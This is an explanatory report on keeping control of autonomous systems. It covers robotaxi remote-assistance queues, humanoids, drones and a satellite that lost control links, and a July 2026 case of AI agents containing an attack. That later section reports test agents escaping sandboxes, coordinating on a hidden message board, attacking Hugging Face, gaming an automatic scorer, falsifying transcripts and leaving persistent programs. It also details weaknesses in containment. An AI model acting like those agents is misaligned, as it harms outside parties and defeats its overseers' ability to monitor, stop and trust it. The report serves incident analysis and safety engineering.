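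### How the wait for an agent grows

A simple calculation shows why a moderate rise in requests can cause long waits. Suppose 70 agents are on duty, each request takes an agent one minute on average, and all requests join a single line. The agents can then answer 70 requests a minute. The number of agents comes from Waymo, but the other figures are illustrative.

On an ordinary evening, 63 requests might arrive per minute, at random moments, keeping the 70 agents busy 90% of the time. A standard queueing formula, which allows for some requests taking longer than others, gives an average wait of only two or three seconds, because with that many agents, one is usually about to become free.

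Now suppose a blackout raises the number to 84 a minute. Each minute, 14 more requests arrive than the agents can answer, so after t minutes about 14t cars are waiting. The agents work through the line at 70 a minute, so a new request has to wait 14t/70, or 0.2t, minutes. Each minute of overload adds 12 seconds to the wait. In general, if λ requests arrive per minute and n agents each answer μ per minute, the wait after t minutes of overload is

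W(t) = (λ/(nμ) − 1) · t.

| Time since the surge began | Cars waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 140 | 2 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 420 | 6 minutes |
| 55 minutes | 770 | 11 minutes |

A one-third increase in requests lengthens the wait from a few seconds to six minutes within half an hour. After the first ten minutes, every new request leads to a stop long enough to appear in California's statistics.

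The last row uses the 55 minutes between the surge and the suspension on 20 December, but the formula is less realistic by then. A car that is waiting for an answer doesn't send another request, so new requests become rarer as more of the fleet stops. With 829 cars, the line could never be longer than 829 or the wait longer than about 12 minutes. Stalled cars can also increase requests by blocking other robotaxis, which may then ask for help too.

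Recovery can take longer than the surge. If requests fall back to 63 a minute after half an hour, the agents can shorten the line by only seven cars a minute, so they need an hour to clear the 420 cars waiting. If the company brings requests back to normal after ten minutes instead, clearing the line takes 20 minutes.

Adding 14 agents during the surge would stop the line from growing but wouldn't shorten it. If new software made half the requests unnecessary, 42 would arrive each minute, and the original 70 agents would clear the line in 15 minutes. If the company halted the service and the cars could park without asking for help, no new requests would come in, and the same agents would clear the line in six minutes.

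If agents serve every city from a single queue, a blackout in San Francisco would also delay answers in Phoenix. Reserving some agents for each city would prevent this, but those agents might then sit idle while cars elsewhere waited.

### Cars that ran out of charge

On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars got stuck in San Francisco, this time because some ran out of charge in gridlock caused by crowds leaving the Independence Day fireworks. The stranded cars blocked traffic for hours, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026).

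Reports differ on how many vehicles were affected. Clark (2026), in *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*, puts the number at around a dozen. The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* describes dozens of cars stuck near the Presidio and Crissy Field, some of which lost power. The smaller figure may leave out cars that were only stuck in traffic.

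A robotaxi uses energy even when it is standing still, because its computers and sensors stay on, as does the heating or air conditioning if there are passengers. If a car has 10 kilowatt-hours left and uses 2.5 kilowatts while it waits, for example, its battery is flat after four hours, so waiting is safe only for a limited time. Until then, an agent can respond to the car's request for help and it can drive on, but once the battery is flat, the car can't be moved remotely. Waymo needed roadside crews and tow trucks, which had to get through the same gridlock that had trapped the cars.

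To prevent this, a company can send cars with little charge away from a large event before it ends. It can also keep some of each car's charge in reserve, but the reserve has to be large enough for the longest jam the company expects, and each car earns less when it can't use its full charge for trips.

### What operators and cities have changed

Waymo told the commission that it had set up an internal alert for sudden increases in questions about broken traffic lights, so that it could respond sooner. It can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives cars there the reason for the dark lights, so they send fewer questions. In the queue example, these two measures correspond to acting after ten minutes instead of thirty and to halving the number of questions, so they should help a lot in another blackout. According to SFCTA, Waymo has also given its hotline dispatchers more training and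 introduced a way to handle the most urgent problems first.

These measures are less useful when the cars meet other unusual conditions. Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026) describes one such case from November 2026. A flood, an earthquake or a burst water main could each cause a wave of requests. An alert for any sudden rise in requests would be more useful than one for traffic lights alone.

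The fleet has also grown. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which cites recall filings, puts it at 4,488 vehicles. If Waymo still had 70 agents on duty, each would be responsible for 64 cars instead of 43. Waymo may well have hired more agents, but at the hearing in March its representatives declined to say when they would increase capacity.

San Francisco now uses geofences to keep robotaxis away from large events, GSMinfo reports. This avoids the queue, the telephone calls and the towing, but it only works for events the city knows about in advance. At the March hearing, city officials said that removing the cars was not the city's job, and Waymo's representatives agreed that the company relied too much on emergency crews to do this. The city and neighboring Contra Costa County plan to use a federal grant to develop ways to coordinate with operators in emergencies.

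After the July gridlock, Lurie asked California for statewide standards for robotaxis during major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). The state has been working on its own emergency rules. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) describes proposed federal standards meant to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews. Senator Markey's office says he is preparing a bill on remote operators and has asked the national road safety regulator to investigate them.

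Police officers have had to learn how to deal with individual cars. In Austin, they knock on the window of an empty Waymo to make it call support. In Phoenix in November 2026, a Waymo at a crash scene began to creep forward when a strip of police tape fell to the ground in front of it. An officer stopped the car by stepping in front of it, and it backed up and left after he contacted Waymo.

A robotaxi that stops for an officer's hand signal can start moving again on its own, whereas a latched emergency stop would hold it in place. AutoSpies, citing a recall filing, describes a crash on 8 May 2026 in which a Waymo car stopped when an officer signaled to it. Passing traffic then briefly hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car rolled forward into another vehicle. Waymo has since updated the software.

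### What the public data cannot show

In January 2026 Waymo's lawyer refused to tell the state commission how many cars had stalled in the blackout, calling the number a "trade secret" (SFist, *Waymo Safety Concerns During Emergencies Being Discussed In SF Hearing*, 2026). Three weeks later Waymo voluntarily published the number, 1,593 stops, but it still claims confidentiality for the same kind of data in its quarterly reports. *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* (Hatlestad, 2026), an opinion piece by a climate campaigner, lists Waymo's redactions in those reports, which include where its cars stop away from the curb and how long they stay there.

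How long the stops lasted matters most. If each of the 1,593 stops had lasted exactly two minutes, the cars would have stood still for a total of 53 hours. Cummings estimates that a problem with a stuck robotaxi typically takes about 20 minutes to resolve, according to GSMinfo. If the blackout stops had averaged that long, the total would be 531 hours. The published count is consistent with either total, and at the March hearing Waymo declined to say how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic.

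It isn't possible to work out how often the cars failed at dark signals either. Waymo has reported more than 7,000 successful crossings, but not how many times a car stopped at a dark signal and waited for an agent. Dividing the 1,593 stops by 7,000 wouldn't give the failure rate, because many of those stops had nothing to do with traffic lights.

Remote assistance capacity is just as hard to judge from outside. The figure of 70 agents is an approximate worldwide total. To calculate the wait on 20 December, an outsider would also need to know how many agents were on duty at 5 p.m., how long each request took them, and how many requests came from other cities. With those numbers, a city could estimate how long its streets would stay blocked after an earthquake.

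## Incidents with robots, aircraft and satellites that lost their control link

During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo cars that got no answer stood still. Other machines have thrashed about, flown into restricted airspace or drifted towards neighboring satellites while their operators tried to regain control. Some had lost their radio link, at least one probably had a working link, and in other cases nobody has published a confirmed cause.

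### The robot on the floor in Beijing

In August 2026 a humanoid robot fell over at the World Robot Conference in Beijing and thrashed its arms and legs while staff tried to hold it down. NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference* says that its remote-control connection had "reportedly failed" before it fell, and that several engineers struggled to switch it off. Pulse Nigeria's *Robot runs wild after remote failure at Beijing World Robot Conference* gives much the same account. Neither article quotes the robot's maker or the organizers, or names a source for the lost connection. Both reproduce posts on X that mention it, also without naming a source.

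The Russian news agency RIA Novosti (2026), relaying the Chinese portal Cnwest, describes a visitor's video of the robot collapsing and rolling around while the stand's staff fail to control it. It doesn't mention a lost link. The fall and the struggle are therefore well supported, but the lost link is still only a rumor. These accounts also omit how long the robot thrashed and what stopped it.

A lost link would explain why a remote control couldn't stop the robot, but not why it thrashed. The robot may have kept carrying out its last command, like the trash barrel in New York. But balance software that kept trying to stand the robot up, or a faulty sensor, could cause similar movements even with a perfect connection. Someone watching a video can't tell which of these happened. The robot's log might show the cause if it recorded when the last command arrived and what commands the software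 then sent to the joints.

The robot was already on the floor, so cutting its motor power would have been fairly safe. A button on its body would have been hard to reach between the flailing limbs. A wireless button that directly cut power to the motors would have been better, provided it did not use the same link as the remote control.

### The dancing robot in California

Early in 2026, a humanoid robot dancing too close to a table at a Haidilao hot pot restaurant in Cupertino, California, slapped the table and sent chopsticks and sauce flying. KTVU's *Dancing robot won't stop routine at Cupertino hot pot restaurant* describes a two-minute video in which an employee tries to pull the robot away and two more come to help her. The robot keeps marching on the spot while they hold it. According to Fox Business' *Restaurant robot goes haywire, sends tableware flying*, it carried on for about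 another minute after hitting the table before staff managed to deactivate it.

Nobody has reported a lost link in the case of the dancing robot that sent plates flying at a Haidilao restaurant in California. The Daily Beast's *Restaurant Staff Struggle to Restrain Dancing Robot Causing Dining Room Chaos*, citing the *Mercury News*, reports that an employee said someone had pressed "crazy dance" in a tight space. Haidilao told NBC News that the robot "was not malfunctioning or out of control" and that its movements were preprogrammed, according to eWeek's *Dancing Robot Goes Haywire at California Restaurant, Sends Plates and Food Flying* (2026). The company also said the robot was closer to the table than usual at a guest's request (SFist, 2026). Haidilao has an interest in denying a malfunction, but its account fits the employee's, so the robot was probably performing a normal dance in too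 small a space.

Even so, three people needed about a minute to stop a robot that was working normally. SFist reports that one of them repeatedly tried to shut it off through an app. In *Watch this restaurant robot malfunction and scatter tableware during live performance*, Jacobs describes her holding on to the robot while apparently searching her phone for the controls. According to The American Bazaar, the robot appeared to be an AgiBot X2, which may have a kill switch that the staff didn't know how to use. If so, the remedy is to train staff and make the switch more visible rather than to improve the radio link.

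When staff deactivated the robot, it froze in the middle of a dance move. This suggests that they stopped its motion without cutting its power, because losing power would have made it go limp in their hands.

An operator can also lose a handheld control by standing within the robot's reach. On 7 September 2026, a humanoid in the Chinese city of Shaoxing kicked the remote out of its operator's hand during a routine test, according to RT en Español's *Un robot fuera de control protagoniza un momento insólito durante una prueba* (2026). The operator dodged a second kick and was unhurt. The developers said the cause was either faulty feedback in the control system or a miscalibrated motion sensor. A colleague standing well out of range with a second stop button would have been a simple precaution.

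### The Fire Scout near Washington

Incidents with unmanned military aircraft tend to be better documented than those with robots at trade shows, because the armed forces have to account for their aircraft. On 2 August 2010, the US Navy was testing a Fire Scout, a pilotless helicopter weighing about 1.4 tonnes, from the Patuxent River air station in Maryland. The ground operators lost contact about 75 minutes after take-off, according to FlightGlobal. The helicopter failed to follow its lost-link program and flew 23 miles north-northwest into the restricted airspace around Washington. It was then about 40 miles from the city, a Navy spokesman said in CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*.

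The operators regained control by switching to another ground station and ordered the helicopter to land. This took about 20 minutes according to *UAV on the loose due to lost link* (2010), a Grams luftfartsblogg repost of an American aviation news item, and about 30 according to the *New York Times*, as cited by IEEE Spectrum. Meanwhile, the military nearly sent fighters to intercept the helicopter. There were no known conflicts with manned aircraft, according to Flying's *Unmanned Navy Copter Goes Rogue in D.C. Airspace*.

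The Navy blamed a software fault that let the helicopter depart from its programmed procedure. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) adds that a user's action contributed. Press accounts differ on the procedure. FlightGlobal says the helicopter should have returned to base, *Flying* says it should have landed, and Engadget's *MQ-8 Fire Scout UAV resists its human oppressors, joyrides over Washington DC* (2010) says it should have circled. All three could be right if it was supposed to fly back, circle the base and then land.

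Losing the link was an ordinary event that the Navy had planned for, and the serious failure was that the plan didn't run. Security Magazine reports that the Navy grounded all six of its Fire Scouts while it investigated. The second ground station limited the damage by giving the operators another way to reach the helicopter.

### The Shadow that flew to Colorado

The US Army lost contact with a Shadow, a small surveillance plane, on 31 January 2017, soon after a catapult launched it from Fort Huachuca in southern Arizona. Two days later, the base said that if the plane had crashed, it had very likely "disintegrated upon impact", according to KTAR's *Army drone disappears during training flight at Arizona base* (2017). A search found nothing, and the Army concluded that the plane had probably come down nearby.

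On 9 February a hiker found the Army aircraft, missing a wing, in a tree near Evergreen, Colorado, Army Times reports. An Army spokeswoman confirmed to Stars and Stripes that it had been outside the Army's control for essentially the whole 630-mile flight.

The Army had taken the loss of contact and an unsuccessful search as evidence that the plane had crashed. The plane's published range, 77 miles according to Fortune (2017) and about 134 according to KTAR, may have made a longer flight seem unlikely. These figures are probably the distance from which operators can control the plane, because KTAR also reports that it can stay in the air for nine hours. At 70 miles per hour, it could fly 630 miles in that time. Searchers therefore need to base the search area for an aircraft that has lost contact on how far its fuel can take it rather than on its radio range.

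Nobody regained control of the plane before it came down. Mark, a pilot who writes for *Flying*, says it flew for more than five hours. It may have run out of fuel, but the Army did not publish a cause at the time. IBTimes UK says an internal investigation traced its route across Arizona and New Mexico, but that doesn't explain why the plane went that way. A radio fault may have cut the link and the plane may then have followed a bad lost-link program, or a single fault may have disabled both the link and the program.

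In The Register's *US military drone goes AWOL, ends up crashing into tree* (2017), defense analyst Paul Scharre compared the plane with a soldier who gets lost near the base. The soldier would not keep walking until he reached Colorado, because he would notice that something was wrong. An aircraft needs explicit instructions, which could tell it to land or shut down its engine once it crosses a boundary that it has no reason to cross.

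### A Reaper with an outdated plan

A lost-link program can also run correctly and still destroy the aircraft. On 6 May 2017, an MQ-9A Reaper, a large armed drone, was returning from a mission in the region that US Central Command covers. One crew had flown the mission and then handed the aircraft over to another crew at the airfield for the landing. The accident report published by the US Department of Defense and a summary by Air Combat Command give this sequence:

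1. On final approach, the landing crew stopped receiving the aircraft's signals, because another Reaper on the ground was transmitting at high power.
2. About a minute later, the crew followed emergency procedure and deliberately cut their own signal to the aircraft, which started its lost-link program.
3. The landing crew's attempt to send the aircraft a new emergency route had failed, so it followed the old one from the mission crew.
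4. The old route led away from the airfield, and the aircraft flew it with its transmitters switched off. Neither crew could restore the link.
5. The aircraft didn't have enough fuel to fly the whole route and return. It crashed 2 hours and 13 minutes after the crew had lost its signals.

The mission crew had not deleted the old route's waypoints before the handover. The route had presumably made sense when the aircraft was far away, but near the runway it sent the aircraft in the wrong direction. This is a risk for any robot whose lost-link behaviour depends on its location. Whoever takes over control should check that the robot has received the new instructions before relying on them. If the upload fails and there is enough fuel to wait, the handover should be delayed.

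In the second step, the crew deliberately stopped transmitting to trigger the instructions already on board, as a fleet server does when it withholds a lease. This method works only as well as those instructions.

### Return, hover, land or continue

Unlike a pallet truck, an aircraft that loses its control link can't switch off its motors where it is, because it has to keep operating to stay safe until it lands. Its makers or operators have to decide in advance what it will do if the link is lost.

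| Lost-link behaviour | Where it suits | Where it can do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | Open country with a clear route home and enough fuel | Near tall obstacles, busy airspace or a base under attack |
| Hover or circle | Brief radio dropouts in quiet airspace | Strong wind, low fuel, or above a crowd |
| Land at once | Empty, level ground, or when the battery is nearly flat | Over water, roads, trees or people |
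| Continue the planned route | Long flights through known gaps in radio coverage | When the plan is out of date or leads into restricted airspace |

Fortune writes that drones out of contact typically hover until someone restores the link, while Mark says they normally fly home. Both are common, but a fixed-wing plane like the Shadow has to keep moving to stay in the air, so at best it can circle instead of hovering.

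Many designs combine the behaviours in sequence. A small drone might hover for a short time in case the link recovers, then fly home, and land early if its battery runs low. The longest time it can afford to hover is

T_hover = T_battery − T_home − T_reserve.

A drone with 12 minutes of battery left, a 7-minute flight home and a 2-minute reserve can wait for 3 minutes. A headwind might lengthen the flight home to 10 minutes, leaving no time to wait. The Reaper's crew faced the same kind of calculation, but with a route to complete as well as a flight home.

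To return or continue, the aircraft must also know where it is. If interference blocks satellite navigation as well as the control link, an aircraft that relies on both could fly in the wrong direction. Circling or landing is then often better, because small navigation errors have less time to grow.

Air traffic controllers also need to know what a drone will do when it loses its control link. If they know it will climb to a certain height and fly straight home, they can clear other aircraft out of the way, but they can't do this if it might do any of four things. If nobody can predict or change what the drone does, someone may have to bring it down by force. Engadget reported that the US Air Force did this to a Reaper over Afghanistan in September 2009.

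### Galaxy 15, the satellite that kept transmitting

On 5 April 2010, the satellite company Intelsat lost the ability to command Galaxy 15, which relayed television to North America. Galaxy 15 was in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, where satellites circle the Earth once a day and so appear to stand still in the sky. They need regular thruster firings to stay in position. Without commands from the ground, Galaxy 15 began to drift east along the orbit towards other satellites.

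Galaxy 15's transmitters stayed on as it drifted, which made the drift a problem for other companies. A relay satellite amplifies whatever it receives on certain frequencies and sends it back to Earth. When Galaxy 15 came close to a satellite using the same frequencies, it could pick up the broadcasts meant for that satellite and send down a second copy that would interfere with the first. Intelsat and the other satellites' owners planned each close pass together. Their options included moving the threatened satellite slightly and sending its programs from larger antennas with narrower beams.

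Intelsat sent Galaxy 15 more than 100,000 commands. They reached the satellite, but its command unit had locked up, so repeating them didn't help. The company also tried a stronger signal, hoping to make the transmitters shut down, but this failed too.

Galaxy 15 could not keep itself facing the Earth and its solar panels facing the sun indefinitely without help from the ground. In December it lost its orientation, the panels no longer produced enough power, and the battery drained. On 23 December the command unit lost power and reset, as designed. The satellite began accepting commands again, and Intelsat put it into a safe mode that ended the interference.

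The satellite had been out of control for 262 days. Engineers had expected it to lose its orientation months earlier, but the rest of the satellite kept working, which delayed its recovery. Intelsat and the manufacturer, Orbital Sciences, concluded that an electrostatic discharge had probably caused the lock-up. Static charge builds up on satellites in that orbit, and a sudden discharge can disrupt their electronics. Intelsat lost control of the same satellite again in August 2022.

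Many spacecraft have a command-loss timer, a watchdog that switches to a backup receiver or restarts equipment if no valid command arrives within a set number of hours or days. Such a timer, on a circuit separate from the command unit, could have restarted that unit within days instead of months. The limit would need to be long enough that a fault at a ground station didn't trigger the timer. A backup receiver with the same weakness might also lock up.

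### Different faults, different remedies

The table gives the most likely weakness in each case. The evidence is strongest for the Reaper, which has a published accident report, and weakest for the robot in Beijing.

| Case | Time to regain control | What ended it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing humanoid | Unknown | Unknown | Apparently no stop that staff could use quickly |
| California humanoid | About a minute after it hit the table | Staff deactivated it | No stop that staff could find quickly |
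| Fire Scout | 20–30 minutes | A second ground station | The lost-link program didn't run |
| Shadow | Never | It came down in a tree | Unpublished; the lost-link behaviour failed or was unsuitable |
| Reaper, 2017 | Never | It ran out of fuel | The lost-link route was out of date |
| Galaxy 15 | 262 days | A flat battery reset the command unit | The command unit had locked up |

An independent power cut would have stopped either humanoid, though the one in California might have fallen on someone. On the Fire Scout, which had made a navigation error, the same device would have caused a crash, possibly onto a house. For aircraft, a second control link and a tested lost-link program are usually more useful. A forced landing or engine cut-off is the last resort.

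Galaxy 15 had the opposite problem from the humanoids. Its operators wanted to cut its power but couldn't, because the power switch depended on the unit that had failed. A robot can have the same weakness if its only off-switch is a menu item on a computer that has frozen, but its owner can still unplug the battery.

### Why these cases can't give a failure rate

One well-documented case proves that a type of failure is possible. Estimating how often it happens also requires knowing how many machines were running, for how long, and how many similar failures went unreported.

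For humanoids, only a rough version of the first number is public. *China's humanoid robots move from exhibition floors to real-world applications* (Liao, 2026) cites an industry report that China shipped more than 40,000 of them in the first half of 2026. If the public had heard of four incidents with these robots, and there were no others, the rate would be about one per 10,000 robots. If only one incident in 100 became public, the true rate would be about one per 100. Shipments are also a poor measure of use, because they count a robot in storage the same as one that performs every evening and has many more chances to hit someone.

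Viral videos are a particularly biased sample of incidents, because a robot that flings sauce across a restaurant attracts more attention than one that fails to stop in a laboratory. Some videos may not show a failure at all. Newsbeast describes one from a shop in the Russian city of Saratov in which a customer pushes a humanoid robot and it kicks and punches back. It is unclear whether the shop staged the scene.

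This bias partly carries over into incident databases. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news reports about AI and labels them automatically. The OECD's *Restaurant Service Robots Cause Disruption and Safety Concerns in Texas and California* (2026) counts the Cupertino dance as an AI incident, partly on the grounds that the staff's struggle indicated "a malfunction or failure to control". Haidilao denies both. The OECD's *Malfunctioning Humanoid Robot Attacks Festival Attendee* (2025) attributes an incident in the Chinese city of Tianjin to "a programming or sensor error", which leaves the cause open. Both entries rely on the monitor's guesses, so they don't confirm that the robots malfunctioned.

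Aircraft records have a different gap. When a drone loses its link and flies home as planned, there is usually no accident report or news story. If 1,000 drones lose their link and 990 return safely, the lost-link program has worked 99% of the time, but a collection of accident reports would contain only the 10 failures. To learn the real success rate, an operator has to log every lost link, including those that end safely.

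## Containing fleets of AI software agents in 2026

The drone and satellite incidents each involved one machine. In July 2026, two companies had to contain hundreds of AI software agents at once. Such an agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by running commands on a computer, reading the results and deciding what to run next.

Stopping many agents poses some of the same problems as stopping a fleet of robots. Some agents may miss the order, each may have more than one route to the outside, and an agent that goes quiet may have stopped or may still be working unobserved. But the number of agents can change by the minute, while a warehouse with 4,000 robots still has 4,000 after a stop order. A scheduling program can start new agents while staff are ending the old ones, so staff also have to block new launches.

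Unlike a moving robot, a software agent needs no distance to stop, and whoever controls the computer it runs on can switch that computer off without the agent's cooperation. But this does not undo what the agent has already done elsewhere. It may have created accounts or left a program running on someone else's machine, and anyone with a copy of the model file behind it can start the model again.

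### The July attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to test how well its models could break into software. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment with no internet access.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the best account of the agents' behavior. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found an unsanctioned message board that other agents had set up on a server OpenAI provided for downloading software. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them went on to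 attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Many of these agents had exercises that were accidentally impossible. They looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer instead, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

All times below are in UTC, and most are from a technical report OpenAI published in August 2026. The times of the first and last actions are from Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions, which *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes.

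| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet and start the main message board |
| 9 July, 02:28 | First action in Hugging Face's reconstruction |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain internal data from a Hugging Face server |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on a Hugging Face machine |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
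| 17 July | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI starts stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were probably responsible |
| 23 July | Staff report that all work using the main model's family has shut down |
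| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of that model and its derivatives |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds one more version from the same family and shuts it down |

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face to 16 July, a day earlier than OpenAI does. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

Hugging Face's security team cut off network access shortly before the attack's last recorded action, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. OpenAI did not end the attack. Many of the agents' runs had already ended early on 12 July, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not determine. An observer who saw activity fall that morning could easily have mistaken the drop for successful containment.

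### Four parts of containment time

The time needed to contain a fleet of agents has four parts: noticing that something is wrong, attributing it to particular agents and their operator, stopping those agents, and confirming that they have stopped. If each step waits for the one before it, the total is

T = T_notice + T_attribute + T_stop + T_confirm.

The steps can overlap, and an operator can save time by stopping suspect agents before knowing everything they have done. OpenAI did this on 19 July, when it began ending the runs without knowing that they were connected to Hugging Face.

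The next table shows when each company reached each step, counted from 04:38 on 11 July, when the agents first obtained Hugging Face's internal data.

| Step | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Within 58 hours | 8 days 7 hours |
| Attribute to OpenAI's agents | 9 days | 9 days |
| Stop | 58 hours, on its own systems | 8 days 13 hours for the first runs |
| Confirm | About 5 days, with some checks unfinished | 12 days, then 18 days after finding another version |

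OpenAI did not notice the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. The alert on 19 July came almost six days after the attack ended, and it concerned a separate intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

The attack fell mostly on a weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), one of the company's improvements is alerting a responder within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI's alert came at about 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, where the company is based.

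Reading a sample of the agents' transcripts might have revealed the message board sooner. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, then 6% of them used the board, and a random sample of 50 transcripts would have had a 95% chance of including at least one from an agent that used it. But the transcripts were extremely long, and the reader would have had to recognize what the agents were doing.

Identifying the source of the attack required evidence from both companies. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it did not know which model was responsible. It had tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety rules blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It instead used an open model on its own computers and did in hours what would usually have taken days. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files its agents had stored elsewhere,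 and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because of the attack, and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation.

When a robot crashes into something, investigators can usually find its owner's name and a serial number at the scene, but they may be able to trace a command from the internet only to a rented computer. RAND's *Infinite Potential* had participants play senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Attributing the attack emerged as a key need because it would shape the international response.

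OpenAI began stopping the runs 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. In that time, agents read 956 stored passwords and keys, including some belonging to the monitoring tool that had raised the alert, and created an administrator account. Software agents can do a lot while people investigate. Hugging Face's records show an average of about 160 actions an hour over the whole attack. At that rate, agents could have taken about 900 actions during the delay on 19 July.

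Confirming containment took longest because ending a run did not remove what its agents had left behind. The new administrator account still existed more than seven hours after OpenAI began stopping the runs. In the first hours of 20 July, staff removed 22 such accounts and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. They also began rebuilding the affected computers, because a computer with altered software may still be compromised after a restart.

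The delay from 23 to 29 July shows the risk of relying on a list of running programs. Staff had reported that everything in the model's family was shut down, but a rarely used version was still running. Checking a random sample is also a poor way to confirm a shutdown. If one of 20,000 agents is still running, a random check of 50 has only a 0.25% chance of finding it.

An agent's own records can also mislead an investigator. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, on a small scale. A robot's faulty computer can similarly report that the robot has stopped when it hasn't, but these agents were trying to deceive the scorer.

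The evidence about OpenAI's response is less independent than the evidence about the attack. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but they accepted free computing credits worth about $400,000, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They did not examine the intrusion of 19 July or how OpenAI contained it, so the times given for these events come from the company's own account.

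### The containment that did not last

OpenAI had contained some of the same behavior a week before the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings or failed to act on them. Around 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack, one team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet.

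| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run, but they decide not to stop it |
| 4 July | The agents' activity overloads the software server, which goes down |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of the server, and take it offline |
| 6 July, 01:16 | A rebuilt server goes online |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its tests of the models' hacking ability |
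| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |

The repair therefore lasted less than two days, and it failed within a day of the tests resuming. Staff had closed the routes they knew about, but agents found others.

The people handling an incident also need to know what other staff have noticed. The staff who investigated the alert on 27 June had seen the message board, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know about it, or understand its importance, when they dealt with the outage in early July.

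OpenAI has since expanded its automatic monitoring of the models' written reasoning and actions. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. If an alert pages them, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. At the average rate of the Hugging Face attack, an hour would still allow about 160 actions, far fewer than 900.

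The company claims that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the run continued after the alert on 27 June, two weeks before the attack. The rule about pausing may therefore help more than the extra alerts, because staff no longer have to prove that something is wrong before they act.

OpenAI is also developing a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers an alert within a short time. This would be a watchdog whose heartbeat is the human response, and the agents must not be able to access that watchdog either.

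### When an agent controls robots

None of the agents in the July incident controlled a robot. Their conditions were also unusual, because some safeguards were off, they had impossible tasks, and many of them ran on a model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. Dividing 700 by the number of agents launched would therefore not give a useful estimate of how often an AI-controlled robot will misbehave. The incident also does not replace the shutdown-resistance trials, because the agents were trying to pass a test rather than to stay on.

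The hidden message board is more relevant to robots. OpenAI had separated the agents from each other, but they were still connected through a software server they all used. In a warehouse, robots that can't exchange messages directly may still share a map server, a message broker or a place to upload logs. If one robot can write something there that another can read, a plan to isolate them must cover that link.

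Shared credentials also make it harder to shut out one agent without shutting out the rest. OpenAI had given many agents the same credentials for the software server. A robot with its own credentials can lose access while the others keep working.

A company might run an AI agent in a data center and let it direct a hundred delivery robots. Switching off the data center would stop the agent but not necessarily the robots. If the company stopped only the robots, the agent could still use its other connections. The company needs to stop both, normally starting with the robots while they can still report their status.

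The owner of a robot fleet also needs to check for anything an agent has left on the robots. On 11 July, agents installed a program on Hugging Face's machines that checked for new instructions every five seconds. Shutting down the agents would not have removed that program. If an agent left a similar program on a delivery robot, the robot could later take orders from someone else, so the owner would have to reinstall the robot's software before returning it to service.

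### Shutting down the internet

OpenAI could stop its agents because the models were running on its own computers. Stopping an AI would be much harder if it had copied itself to computers around the world. Vermeer (2025) considers this case in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for the American research organization RAND. He assumes that the AI poses an imminent threat to humanity or to the survival of the US government, and looks for measures the United States could take quickly and alone.

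One option is to shut down the internet so that the copies can't spread or coordinate. Vermeer concludes that this is unlikely to work fully, for reasons that depend on the method.

| Method | What it would require | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Stop routing traffic between networks | Control of nearly all the largest network operators, many of them outside the US | A capable AI might find routes through smaller or private networks |
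| Shut down the internet's address directory | Control of the 12 organizations that run its main servers, nine of them based in the US | Other computers keep copies, and an AI could use numerical addresses directly |
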